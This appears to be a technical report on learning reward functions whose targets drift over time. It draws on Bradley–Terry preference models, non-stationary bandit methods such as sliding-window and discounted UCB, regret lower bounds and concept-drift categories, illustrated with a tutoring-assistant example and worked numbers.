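# Tracking drifting reward functions with non-stationary bandit and concept-drift methods

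## Reward functions, bandits and drift

A reward function is a rule that scores every action or answer by how good it is to the people concerned. Nobody can write that rule down for something like a helpful reply, so developers of chat assistants and recommender systems estimate it from feedback such as clicks, ratings and choices between two answers. Most of their methods treat the rule as fixed, even though what people want changes. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on how people's dealings with AI systems develop over months, lists age, personality change and new circumstances among the reasons a user's goals change, and notes that common training and evaluation methods assume fixed preferences. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds a similar assumption in most of the methods that personalize language models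 by trial and error.

Two older fields have studied problems without a fixed target for decades. Bandit theory studies repeated choice under uncertainty, including cases where the payoffs change over time. Research on data streams studies what happens when the relationship a predictor has learned changes, a problem called concept drift.

### Learning a reward function from comparisons

A reward model is a learned estimate of the reward function, usually a neural network. Its training data are mostly comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, which is easier than putting a score on each. To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

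P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A has reward 1.5 and B has reward 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 73%. A difference of 2 raises that to 88%, and equal rewards give 50%. Training adjusts the network so that its reward differences make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 1.5 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

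Suppose that users preferred answer A to answer B 80% of the time last year, but only 20% of the time this year. A developer pools 3,000 comparisons from last year with 1,000 from this year. A won 2,400 of the old comparisons and 200 of the new ones, or 65% of the total. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that whenever some set of scores can reproduce the choice probabilities in the data, minimizing the standard Bradley–Terry loss recovers those probabilities. With only two answers, such scores always exist unless the vote is unanimous. The fitted model therefore scores A higher than B by ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62, and predicts that 65% of people will choose A. That matches neither year, and it ranks A first although users now prefer B. If users keep choosing A 20% of the time, the model will rank B first only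 once the developer has more than 3,000 new comparisons.

With more than two answers, a model fitted to pooled labels can rank first an answer that was never anyone's favourite. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the date of the comparison. They proved that, for pairs drawn uniformly at random, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. Suppose there are four answers and two equally large batches of labels from people who choose without error. Last year's people ranked the answers A, B, C, D, and this year's rank them D, B, C, A. On average, B beats a rival two times in three, A and D one time in two, and C one time in three. The pooled model therefore ranks B first,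 though nobody ranked it first in either year. B is a defensible compromise if the batches come from two groups who both still exist, but it is harder to defend if they come from the same people, whose preferences have changed.

More data of the same kind will not fix this. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) restates the result that the estimate converges to the Borda ranking even with infinitely many samples. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) describe the same fault in terms of drift: standard preference training treats a change in people's preferences as label noise and gives outdated labels the same weight as current ones. Their remedy starts from a Bradley–Terry model with time-dependent rewards.

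### Choosing while learning

An assistant in use affects what feedback it gets by choosing which answers to show, whereas a reward model trains on feedback already collected. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested this setting with a tutor that can answer in six styles: formal proof, worked example, Socratic questions, analogy, concise summary or step-by-step explanation. Each student, played by a language model with a hidden taste profile, asks 24 questions and picks between two answers to each. On students and topics kept out of development, their method removed 44–48% of the avoidable loss that comes from showing random pairs. Each student's taste stays fixed for the whole session, which makes the problem easier than tracking tastes that drift.

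It becomes simpler still if the tutor shows one answer and the student rates it between 0 and 1. This is a basic bandit problem. The learner has several options, called arms after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that gave the field its name. In each round it picks one arm and receives feedback on that arm alone. The horizon, T, is the number of rounds over which the learner is judged. Slivkins (2019) points out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that a learner that only ever plays one arm cannot find out that another is better. It has to spend some rounds on exploration, trying options to learn about them, and the rest on exploitation, using the option that looks best.

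A well-known way to divide the rounds is upper-confidence-bound (UCB) choice. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the version known as UCB1. After trying every arm once, the learner computes an index for each arm and plays the arm with the highest:

index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds played and n the number of times the learner has tried that arm. The second term accounts for the learner's uncertainty about the arm. It is large for an arm with few trials, shrinks each time the learner tries the arm, and grows slowly while the learner tries others. The learner therefore chooses an arm either because it has done well or because the learner knows little about it. If the reward function never changes, the loss grows only with the logarithm of t.

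UCB1 rarely tries lower-rated options, which becomes a problem when the student's preferences change. Suppose the student rates the tutor's concise answers 0.7 on average and its Socratic ones 0.4. If the observed averages match those values exactly, UCB1 will have tried the Socratic style about 77 times by round 1,000, about 156 times by round 10,000 and about 232 times by round 100,000. That is roughly one trial every 1,200 rounds over the last 90,000, and the gaps keep growing. Now suppose the student comes to rate Socratic answers 0.9 during those rounds. Concise answers still earn 0.7, so the tutor will see no change in its feedback until it next tries the Socratic style.

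Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, mention in a footnote that an arm's rewards may change while nobody plays it, a detail that makes no difference in the stationary problem. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, distinguishes estimating an arm's current reward from monitoring the arms not in use. Less noisy feedback makes estimation easier but does not remove the need for monitoring, because even with noise-free rewards an inferior arm can become the best one while the reward of the arm in play stays the same. Many tracking methods therefore include forced exploration, which means scheduled trials of options that look inferior.

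If the style in use gets worse, new ratings reflect the decline, but a lifetime average falls slowly. An average of 0.7 over 10,000 ratings falls to 0.4 only after another 15,000 ratings averaging 0.2. This is the pooled-label problem again, which is why some methods drop or discount old observations.

### Regret against a moving best option

Bandit theory measures a learner by its regret, the reward it lost compared with a reference player. The choice of reference player matters a great deal under drift. One such player always picks the single option that would have earned the most if played in every round. Another picks the best option in each round, and the loss against this player is called dynamic regret. Dynamic regret is the sum over rounds of μ*(t) − μ(t, a), where μ*(t) is the highest mean reward available in round t and μ(t, a) is the mean reward of the learner's chosen option a.

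Four rounds are enough for the two measures to differ. The student's taste changes after round 2, and the tutor switches style after one bad round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Step-by-step | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Best of each moment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Tutor: concise three times, then step-by-step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

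The best single style is step-by-step, with a total reward of 2.6. The tutor's regret against it is −0.1, which would count as flawless. The tutor's dynamic regret is 0.7, all from round 3. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, point out that the gap between the best fixed option and the best option in each round can grow in proportion to the horizon, so a small regret against the best fixed option does not guarantee that a learner keeps up with changing rewards.

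Dynamic regret is a harsh measure, though, because it compares the learner with a reference player who knows about every change in advance. Some of the learner's regret therefore comes from having to discover the changes. The tutor in the table reacted to the first bad rating it got and still incurred a regret of 0.7, because it had no sign of the change before round 3.

### Counting changes and adding them up

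How large that price must be depends on how much the reward function moves, and theorists measure movement in two ways. The number of changes, S, counts the moments at which any option's mean reward changes. The variation budget, V, adds up the sizes of the changes, taking for each step the largest change in any single option:

V = sum over t from 1 to T − 1 of max over options k of |μ(t+1, k) − μ(t, k)|

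The four-round table has one change, after round 2, so S = 1. The concise style loses 0.6 and the step-by-step style gains 0.5. V includes only the larger of these two movements, so V = 0.6.

Two cases over 1,000 rounds show how S and V differ. The step-by-step style stays at 0.5 in both. In the first case, the concise style drops from 0.8 to 0.2 between rounds 500 and 501, so S = 1 and V = 0.6. This reward function is piecewise stationary, meaning that it is constant between abrupt changes. In the second case, the concise style makes the same descent in 600 steps of 0.001 each, so V is still 0.6 but S is 600. A performance guarantee stated in terms of S is much weaker for the slow descent, while one stated in terms of V is the same for both cases. Besbes and colleagues illustrate the point about V with a figure of two reward paths that use the same variation budget of 3, one by moving continuously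 over the whole horizon and the other within its first third.

Neither number measures quite what a user would care about. If every style becomes 0.2 more enjoyable overnight, V rises by 0.2, although the right choice is the same and comparisons between answers would not detect the change. A taste that swings by 0.6 and back ten times has V = 12, even though it ends where it began. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) uses a narrower S that counts only changes in which option is best. The sudden drop and the 600-step descent both have S = 1 under this definition, because the concise style falls below 0.5 once in each.

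Notation varies between papers. Garivier and Moulines write Υ_T for the number of changes. Zhang writes L for the number of constant segments, which is S + 1, and Δ for the quantity this report calls V.

Both quantities are measured over rounds, and a round has no fixed length in calendar time. A taste that drifts steadily by 0.6 over a year has V = 0.6 whether the assistant answers one question a day or a thousand. But T is 365 in the first case and 365,000 in the second, and the number of available ratings grows with T.

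### Kinds of drift

Research on data streams classifies changes by their shape. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a drift by its starting point, its end point and the width between them, which is zero for an abrupt change. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, illustrates the main shapes with a newspaper reader called Kate. When Kate is assigned to write about meat prices in New Zealand, her new interest in them is a sudden drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives a larger example of sudden drift, the change in consumer behaviour at the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic. Kate's tastes drift gradually when she warms to the idea of buying a flat and prefers property news more and more often. Her old and new tastes coexist for a while as the new one slowly takes over. Her interest in the biographies of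 Formula 1 drivers is a recurring drift because it returns some time after a race, though on no exact schedule.

In incremental drift, a single taste moves through intermediate stages, as when a student improving at algebra wants slightly less explanation every month. Bandit papers tend not to distinguish this from gradual drift, and the two differ little in their mean rewards. If Kate's taste drifts gradually, so that she wants property news on 10% of evenings, then 50%, then 90%, the average reward for property news rises smoothly, although on any given evening she has one of two definite tastes. The individual labels do differ between the two kinds of drift. Early in a gradual drift, only a few labels reflect the new taste, and Žliobaitė notes that these are easy to mistake for random noise.

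Drift can also be real, when people judge the same item differently than before, or virtual, when the items are new but the way people judge them is unchanged. If a student used to enjoy long proofs and now marks the same proofs down, the drift is real. If she moves from algebra to statistics and wants the same kind of answer as before, the drift is virtual, but a reward model trained on her algebra ratings may still fail because its training data included no statistics answers. Real drift can be measured in people within weeks. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that 28 days of daily conversations with an AI shifted participants' preferences towards AI and away from humans as partners for personal talk, but only when the conversations turned personal.

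Real drift can also occur without any individual changing their mind. Son and colleagues list shifts in the make-up of the labelling group as one cause. Without a record of who gave each label, a reward model cannot distinguish these shifts from changes in individual labellers' preferences.

The distinction between real and virtual drift seems to matter for reward models, contrary to Žliobaitė's view that it is inessential in practice because a predictor needs updating either way. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) defines virtual drift as change that leaves every earlier judgement valid and real drift as change that overturns some of them. Old labels are therefore still true but incomplete after virtual drift, so discarding them is a waste, whereas after real drift some are false and the model should forget those. Virtual drift is also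 easier to detect, because new kinds of question can be spotted without labels, while a change in how people judge familiar answers typically takes fresh labels to detect.

Labels cost money or try users' patience. A learner that relies on many past labels gets a steady estimate, but the reward function may have changed since those labels were collected. Using only a few recent labels keeps the estimate current but makes it noisy, and it requires a constant supply of new labels. This tradeoff raises the questions of how fast a learner can track a changing reward function, how many labels that takes, and for which kinds of change it is feasible at all. A user who changes her mind overnight and a public whose values shift over a decade can have the same V, but there is no reason to expect one method to suit both.

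## The loss no tracking method can avoid

A lower bound is a proof that every possible learner loses at least a certain amount of reward in some environment of a given kind. It separates the regret that a better method could avoid from the regret inherent in the problem. Most lower bounds give only the rate at which the loss grows with the horizon, up to an unspecified constant factor. The worked figures below that come from such a rate use a constant of 1, so they are good for comparing environments but do not predict what a particular tutor would lose.

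### Hiding an improvement

Garivier and Moulines proved their bound by considering a case where an option improves while the learner is not trying it. The tutor whose student rates concise answers 0.7 and Socratic ones 0.4 can illustrate the argument, which compares two worlds of T rounds each.

Nothing changes in the first world. Let n be the average number of Socratic answers the learner gives there. Each one adds 0.3 to the learner's regret, which therefore averages 0.3n.

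To build the second world, we divide the T rounds into 2n blocks of T/(2n) rounds. With n trials and 2n blocks, at least one block contains half a trial or less on average. In the second world, the student rates Socratic answers 0.9 in that block and nowhere else. The learner has at least an even chance of not trying the Socratic style during the block. If it doesn't try it, it gets the same feedback as in the first world, so it gives concise answers throughout the block and loses 0.2 a round. The expected loss is therefore at least ½ × 0.2 × T/(2n), or 0.05T/n.

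A learner can make the first regret small by choosing a small n, but that makes the second one large. The product of the two is at least 0.3n × 0.05T/n = 0.015T for every n, so at least one of them is √(0.015T) or more, which is about 122 over a million rounds.

This version covers only cases where the learner never tries the improved option. Garivier and Moulines also cover learners that try it a few times, since a few noisy ratings may not reveal the improvement. They measure how much the learner can learn from one rating (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions of ratings) and choose the block length accordingly. They conclude that regret in the changed world is at least C × T / (regret in the unchanged world), where C does not depend on T. So no learner can guarantee regret below order √T in both worlds.

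UCB1 does badly by this measure because it rarely tries inferior options, which is also why it does well in a fixed world. The number of times it tries an inferior option grows only with log T, so its regret after a hidden improvement can reach order T/log T. Over a million rounds, T/log T is about 72,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. In the tutor example, UCB1's trials of the Socratic style are about 3,000 rounds apart by round 100,000. An improvement that starts just after one trial and ends before the next adds about 600 to the regret, and UCB1 never observes it. Any other learner with logarithmic regret in a fixed world has the same weakness.

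Regret of order √T also occurs when nothing changes, but only if the gap between the options shrinks as the horizon grows, so that the learner never has enough data to tell them apart. Garivier and Moulines point out that their bound holds even when the gap is fixed. A student with strong, obvious preferences is therefore an easy case only if those preferences cannot change.

Zhang derived the same tradeoff for noise-free rewards. In the problems Zhang studied, the usual option always gives a reward of 0.5, while a challenger gives 0.5 − g but may rise once to 0.5 + g. With two options, a learner that accepts a regret of r if the rewards never change can limit its worst-case regret after a change to order g√T + g²T/(r + g), and no learner can do better. The learner can achieve this by trying the challenger at random with a fixed probability.

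With g = 0.25 and a million rounds, an average of ten random trials leads to an expected regret of 2.5 if nothing changes, but the regret can reach about 25,000 if the challenger improves early on. An average of a thousand trials raises the first figure to 250 and lowers the second to about 500. Beyond that, more trials add more regret than they prevent. Each trial gives the student a kind of answer that, on the evidence so far, she likes less.

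### Two standard rates

An adversary (the imagined opponent who sets the rewards) can repeat the trick at each change, so with S changes the unavoidable regret is of order √((S+1)T). The bound follows from splitting the T rounds into S + 1 separate bandit problems of T/(S+1) rounds each. A learner needs about 1/ε² trials to tell apart two options whose mean rewards differ by ε, so over m rounds it cannot reliably find the better one if the difference is 1/√m. Choosing wrongly for much of that time adds about m × 1/√m = √m regret. Summing over the S + 1 problems gives (S+1) × √(T/(S+1)) = √((S+1)T).

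Monitoring also leads to the same rate. If the learner tries a neglected option in a fraction p of rounds, the trials add about pT to the loss. Each of the S changes goes unnoticed for about 1/p rounds, which adds about S/p in total. The sum, pT + S/p, is smallest when p = √(S/T), where it equals 2√(ST). Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, explain why a learner generally needs to explore this often. They also restate an earlier theorem that the square-root rate is unavoidable even if rewards are noise-free and the learner knows the number of changes in advance.

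If the limit is on the variation budget V, the corresponding rate is V^(1/3)T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues derived it from an environment made of equal batches. In each batch one option, picked at random, has a mean reward of 1/2 + ε and the rest have 1/2. The derivation takes three steps:

1. With batches of m rounds, the adversary sets ε to about 1/√m, which is too small for the learner to find the good option in time. Each batch then costs about √m, and all T/m batches together cost T/√m.
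2. Shorter batches would cost the learner more, but they use up more variation, because the good option changes T/m times by 1/√m each time. The total is T/m^(3/2).
3. Setting that total equal to V gives m = (T/V)^(2/3), and the loss T/√m becomes V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

For T = 1,000,000 rounds and V = 1, the batches last 10,000 rounds and the good option is better by 0.01. The learner loses about 100 per batch and 10,000 in all, which is ten times the √T loss when rewards are fixed. With K options the rate is (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), which *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) derives compactly.

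Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) state in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that the best achievable regret, even for a learner that knows S and V, is the smaller of the two rates, apart from logarithmic factors and a √T term for the learner's ordinary regret. Whether a learner can reach these rates without knowing S and V is a separate problem. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) proves a lower bound for environments that limit both quantities at once.

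The two 1,000-round cases described earlier, in which the concise style falls from 0.8 to 0.2, show how much the choice of rate matters:

| | S | V | √((S+1)T) | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sudden drop | 1 | 0.6 | 45 | 84 |
| Descent in 600 steps | 600 | 0.6 | 775 | 84 |

If all changes have the same size h, the counted rate is the smaller one when the changes are more than about 1/h² rounds apart, which is roughly how many ratings a learner needs to notice one. Noticing a change of 0.6 takes about three rounds, and noticing a change of 0.001 takes about a million.

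Even 84 is too high for the slow descent. The method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues achieves the √((S+1)T) rate, up to logarithmic factors and the number of options, where S counts only changes in which option is best. The slow descent has one such change, so its figure is also 45. This is consistent with the lower bound for V, because Besbes and colleagues' hard environment needs a new best option in every batch. A taste that drifts in one direction and overtakes another once is much easier to track than one that keeps reversing, even with the same V.

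### Change that never stops

The regret rates so far grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. This requires the environment to stop changing, or at least to change more and more rarely. If people's preferences keep moving at the same pace, V grows in proportion to T, and Besbes and colleagues note that the worst-case regret then does too. Gerogiannis and colleagues likewise note that, under gradual change, a learner can guarantee sublinear regret only if the changes shrink fast enough.

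Linear regret sounds like failure, since a learner that chose at random would also have it. But some linear regrets are far smaller than others, and under permanent drift the useful quantity is the average loss per round. If the reward function varies by v per round, then V = vT and

(vT)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) = v^(1/3) × T

so the average loss is of order v^(1/3). For v = 10^−6 it is 0.01, or 1% of the full range of rewards. More time does not reduce it, because old ratings go out of date as fast as new ones come in.

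The cube root means that drift has to be very slow before the loss becomes small. Halving the loss takes an eightfold reduction in v. A developer can reduce v by collecting more ratings in the same period, but can't slow the change in people's tastes. Suppose a taste moves by 0.6 a year. With one rating a day, v is about 0.0016 and the average loss is about 0.12. With a thousand ratings a day, v is about 1.6 × 10^−6 and the average loss is about 0.012, so a thousand times as much feedback reduces the loss tenfold. These losses are for the worst environment with the given v.

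Abrupt changes that recur at a fixed rate also produce linear regret. If rewards change in a share r of rounds, then S = rT and √(ST) = √r × T, so the average loss per round is of order √r. One change every 10,000 rounds gives a loss of 0.01, the same as steady variation of 10^−6 per round. Garivier and Moulines show that a sliding-window learner achieves a loss close to this, of order √(r log(1/r)), or about 0.03 in this example. The constant in their guarantee grows quickly as the options' average rewards get closer together.

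If the taste that moves by 0.6 a year did so in one abrupt change instead, the loss would be about 0.05 with one rating a day and 0.002 with a thousand. Both are lower than under steady drift, and the advantage grows with the number of ratings. The unknown constants make the exact ratios unreliable, but the difference in exponents suggests that extra feedback helps more against rare sudden changes than against continual drift.

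### What smooth drift saves

Limiting how fast rewards can drift does not lower the order of the unavoidable loss compared with a budget V of the same total size, even though the budget allows sudden jumps and a slowly drifting taste has none. Krishnamurthy and Gopalan (2021), in *On Slowly-varying Non-stationary Bandits*, studied rewards that can move by at most δ in any one round. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives a method whose average loss under such drift is of order δ^(1/3), and conjectures that this is the best possible. Suk (2024) reports in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* that Krishnamurthy and Gopalan proved this.

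Jia, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, found a gain when the direction of drift must also change gradually. They write each option's mean reward in round t as f(t/T), where f is a curve on the interval from 0 to 1, and classify the curves by a smoothness level β. At β = 1 the curve has a limited slope but may turn a sharp corner. At β = 2 the slope can change only at a limited rate, and higher levels restrict further derivatives. They proved that the worst-case regret is at least of order T^((β+1)/(2β+1)) for every whole number β.

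The exponent comes from the same hiding argument. Suppose the adversary shifts an option's reward for a fraction d of the horizon and then returns it to its original value. Smoothness limits the height of this bump to about d^β. The learner cannot reliably detect the bump if its squared height times its number of rounds, d^(2β) × dT, is about 1, which gives d = T^(−1/(2β+1)). Repeating the bump over the whole horizon causes a total loss of about d^β × T, which is the stated rate.

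Over a million rounds with β = 1, each bump lasts 10,000 rounds and is 0.01 high, and the total loss is 10,000. This matches the earlier batch example with V = 1. With β = 2, a bump can last 63,000 rounds but is only 0.004 high, and the loss falls to about 4,000. As β increases, the rate approaches √T, so the loss under extremely smooth drift would be little more than in the worst case with fixed rewards.

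For β = 2, Jia and colleagues also gave a method that restarts on a fixed schedule, without estimating trends, and achieves the T^(3/5) rate up to logarithmic factors. To fool it, the adversary must keep an option bad until the learner stops trying it and then make its reward rise. Because curvature is limited, the reward can climb steeply only well after the last flat stretch of its curve, so the adversary can't do this often.

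The condition for β = 2 excludes even some tastes that never jump. For example, a taste that rises steadily and then, after some piece of news, falls steadily violates it because the path has a sharp corner. One person's changes of mind often won't be smooth enough to meet the condition, though the average opinion of a large population might be.

The exponents also assume that a larger T means more ratings collected during the same change. If the drift instead continues for longer, regret is again linear in T. Let c be the most that the slope can change per round. With time rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the curvature is cT², and Jia and colleagues' bound for one changing option becomes T^(3/5) × (cT²)^(1/5) = c^(1/5) × T. For example, a taste that swings smoothly from 0 to 1 and back every 3.14 million rounds never moves faster than 10^−6 per round, and its c is about 2 × 10^−12. The bound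 then gives an average loss of about 0.005 per round, roughly half the 0.01 that the speed limit alone would give.

Suk extended the rate to every positive β, including fractions, and showed that a learner can achieve it up to logarithmic factors without being told how smooth the drift is. Suk's condition applies to the gap between each option and the current best, so movements that all options share do not count. The condition is more restrictive in one respect, because the gap can have a corner even when both rewards are perfectly smooth. When one option overtakes another at a steady pace, the overtaken option's gap is zero until the crossing and then rises in a straight line, so an ordinary crossing does not meet the condition for β = 2.

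Random drift can cause still less loss, even when it is not smooth. *Adapting to a Changing Environment* (Slivkins and Upfal, 2008) assumes that each option's mean reward follows a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Jia and colleagues report the optimal loss per round to be of order kσ², where k is the number of options and σ² is the variance of the drift per round. With two options and σ = 0.001, kσ² is 0.000002, compared with about 0.1 in the worst case for the same amount of variation.

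A rate this low is possible only if each play reveals the option's exact mean. With noisy ratings, a rough calculation puts the average loss at about σ, or 0.001. Averaging m ratings leaves an error of about 1/√m from noise and σ√m from drift, and the two balance at m = 1/σ, where both equal √σ. The learner therefore confuses two options only when they are within about √σ of each other. This happens in a fraction of about √σ of rounds, and each mistake loses about √σ, which gives the average of σ. This is a hundred times below the worst case, because two random walks are usually far apart, while the adversary keeps the options barely distinguishable all the time.

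The predictability of changes matters as well as their speed. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) bounds the average loss of Thompson sampling, a method that plays each option with the probability that it is currently the best, given a statistical model of how rewards evolve. The bound depends on the entropy rate of the best option, which is how uncertain the best option in the next round is to someone who knows the best option in every earlier round. If two options swap places at random with a small probability r per round, the entropy rate is about r log(1/r), the quantity under the square root in Garivier and Moulines's result. A student who always wants short answers on weekdays and long ones at weekends changes her preference twice a week, but the entropy rate of her best option is zero because her changes follow the calendar.

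## Sliding windows, discounting and scheduled restarts

The simplest tracking methods forget old feedback at a fixed rate, whether or not anything has changed. *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) calls these methods passive, in contrast to active methods, which look for evidence of a change before discarding anything. The developer's main decision with a passive method is how quickly it should forget.

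### Sliding-window UCB

Garivier and Moulines turned UCB1 into a tracking method, SW-UCB, by computing both parts of its index from the last w rounds only. (They write τ for w.) For rewards between 0 and 1, the index of an option is

index = average reward in the last w rounds + √(ξ log(min(t, w)) / n)

Here n is the number of times the learner tried the option within those w rounds, and ξ is a constant that must be above 1/2 for their proof to hold. The window spans a fixed number of rounds, so it holds few ratings of an option the learner rarely tries.

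With a sliding window, the average reflects a decline sooner. If ratings drop from 0.7 to 0.2, an average over the last 429 rounds falls to 0.4 after about 260 rounds of continued use, however long the tutor has been running. The lifetime average in the earlier example took 15,000 rounds.

It also keeps the learner exploring. As old trials of an option leave the window, n falls and the second term grows until the learner tries the option again. For the student who rates concise answers 0.7 and Socratic ones 0.4, with w = 429 and ξ = 1/2, the two indices are equal when the window holds about 20 Socratic answers, assuming the observed averages match her ratings. The tutor therefore gives a Socratic answer roughly every 21 rounds, whereas UCB1 had slowed to one every 1,200. This lets SW-UCB adapt quickly if the student comes to prefer Socratic answers, but until then it loses about 0.014 per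 round, or 140 over 10,000 rounds, by giving answers she likes less.

Garivier and Moulines proved that the expected number of rounds in which SW-UCB plays a given option while a better one exists is at most

C × T log w / w + w × S + log² w

The first term covers estimation. The horizon contains T/w windows, and in each one the learner may need about 4ξ log w / gap² trials to tell that the option is inferior, so C grows with 1/gap². Here the gap is the smallest difference between this option and the best one over the rounds when this option isn't the best. For the tutor, the proof allows 135 Socratic answers per window, well above the 20 in the calculation. The second term covers stale data. For up to w rounds after each of the S changes, the window still contains ratings from before the change, and the proof counts all those rounds as wasted. The last term covers misleading averages early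 on and is small.

Lengthening the window reduces the first term and increases the second. Ignoring the logarithm and the constant C, T/w + wS is smallest when w = √(T/S). Garivier and Moulines include the logarithm and recommend

w = 2√(T log T / S)

For T = 10,000 and S = 2, this gives a window of 429 rounds. If the gap stays fixed, the number of wrong choices with this window is of order √(ST log T), which exceeds the unavoidable rate by only a factor of √(log T).

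A developer who expects changes at a steady rate of r per round can set the window to 2√(log(1/r)/r) without knowing the horizon. For one change every 5,000 rounds, the window is 413 rounds.

### Discounted UCB

A window gives a rating full weight until the day it drops out. Discounted UCB (D-UCB), which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006 and Garivier and Moulines analysed, multiplies the weight of every past rating by a discount factor γ each round. A rating from k rounds ago then has weight γ^k. The index becomes

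index = discounted average reward + 2√(ξ log n / N)

where N is the sum of the weights of the option's own ratings and n is the sum for all options together. An untried option's N shrinks every round, so its index rises and the learner eventually returns to it, as in SW-UCB.

The second term in D-UCB has a factor of 2 because old ratings never vanish completely, so some bias always remains after a change. Half of the term covers this bias and the other half covers noise. In SW-UCB, the average is unbiased once the window contains only ratings from after the change.

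If m = 1/(1−γ) is the effective memory, the bound for D-UCB is of order (T/m + S × m) × log m. The logarithm now multiplies the stale-data cost too, since the old ratings need about m log m rounds to fade to insignificance. Garivier and Moulines choose

γ = 1 − ¼√(S/T)

which for T = 10,000 and S = 2 gives γ ≈ 0.9965 and a memory of about 283 rounds. The resulting rate is √(ST) log T, slightly worse than for the window. The leading constant is also about 11 times larger, but that may say more about the proof than about the method, given how close the two were in simulation. D-UCB is also cheaper to run. It needs only two running totals per option, whereas SW-UCB has to store the last w choices and rewards.

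### Two simulations

Garivier and Moulines compared both methods with UCB1 and with EXP3.S, a randomized method for changing rewards. Their first simulation had three options with yes-or-no rewards over 10,000 rounds. The success rates were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except that the third option's rate was 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. They set γ to 0.9975 and used a window of about 1,200 rounds, nearly three times what the formula above gives.

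UCB1 did best at first, and it reacted very fast when the third option improved because it had tried that option too few times to rule it out. After round 5,000, it was very slow to return to the first option. Ignoring exploration, an average of 2,000 ratings at 0.9 falls to 0.5 only after 8,000 more ratings at 0.4, and only 5,000 rounds remained. SW-UCB and D-UCB performed almost equally well and wasted much less time after the changes than UCB1 or EXP3.S.

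The second simulation had no abrupt changes. One option stayed at 0.5, and the other followed a cosine wave between 0.1 and 0.9. SW-UCB and D-UCB tracked the cycles with almost the same regret, EXP3.S tracked them less well, and UCB1 failed to identify the current best option. The guarantees above are useless here because the rewards change in nearly every round, which makes S close to T. It is encouraging that SW-UCB and D-UCB worked anyway. In the first simulation, however, Garivier and Moulines had tuned the parameters to the horizon and the number of changes, neither of which a developer tracking real users would know.

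### Choosing the memory under steady drift

For a taste that moves all the time, counting changes gives no guidance, but a direct calculation does. Suppose the mean rating of one option drifts by δ from each label to the next, and that individual ratings scatter around the mean with standard deviation σ. The average of the last w labels has two errors:

- It lags behind the current mean by about δw/2, because its labels are on average w/2 steps old.
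- It has a random error with variance σ²/w.

The expected squared error is therefore about (δw/2)² + σ²/w. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives δ²w/2 = σ²/w², and so

w = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

For the concise style's slow decline of 0.001 per round, with a rating in every round and σ = 0.3, the best window is (2 × 0.09 / 0.000001)^(1/3), or about 56 labels.

| Window (labels) | Lag | Random error | Typical total error |
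|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 56 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| 300 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.151 |

With the best window, the error is proportional to the cube root of δ. If the taste drifts ten times more slowly, the best window is 4.6 times as long, at 262 labels, but the error only falls from 0.049 to 0.023. The worst-case loss under permanent drift also scales with the cube root of δ.

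Discounting does as well as a sliding window under steady drift. A discounted average with memory m lags by about δm and has variance σ²/(2m), the same as a window of length 2m. The best memory is therefore half the best window, or 28 labels in the example. The average age of the labels matters, but the shape of the weights makes little difference.

Because δ is the drift per label, it depends on how often the learner tries the option. If the tutor gives concise answers only once in 20 rounds, the mean moves by 0.02 between labels. The best window is then 7.7 labels, which cover 153 rounds, and the typical error is 0.13. So the rarely used option needs a window almost three times as long, in rounds, as the one in constant use, but SW-UCB applies the same window to both.

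### Discounting as a Kalman filter

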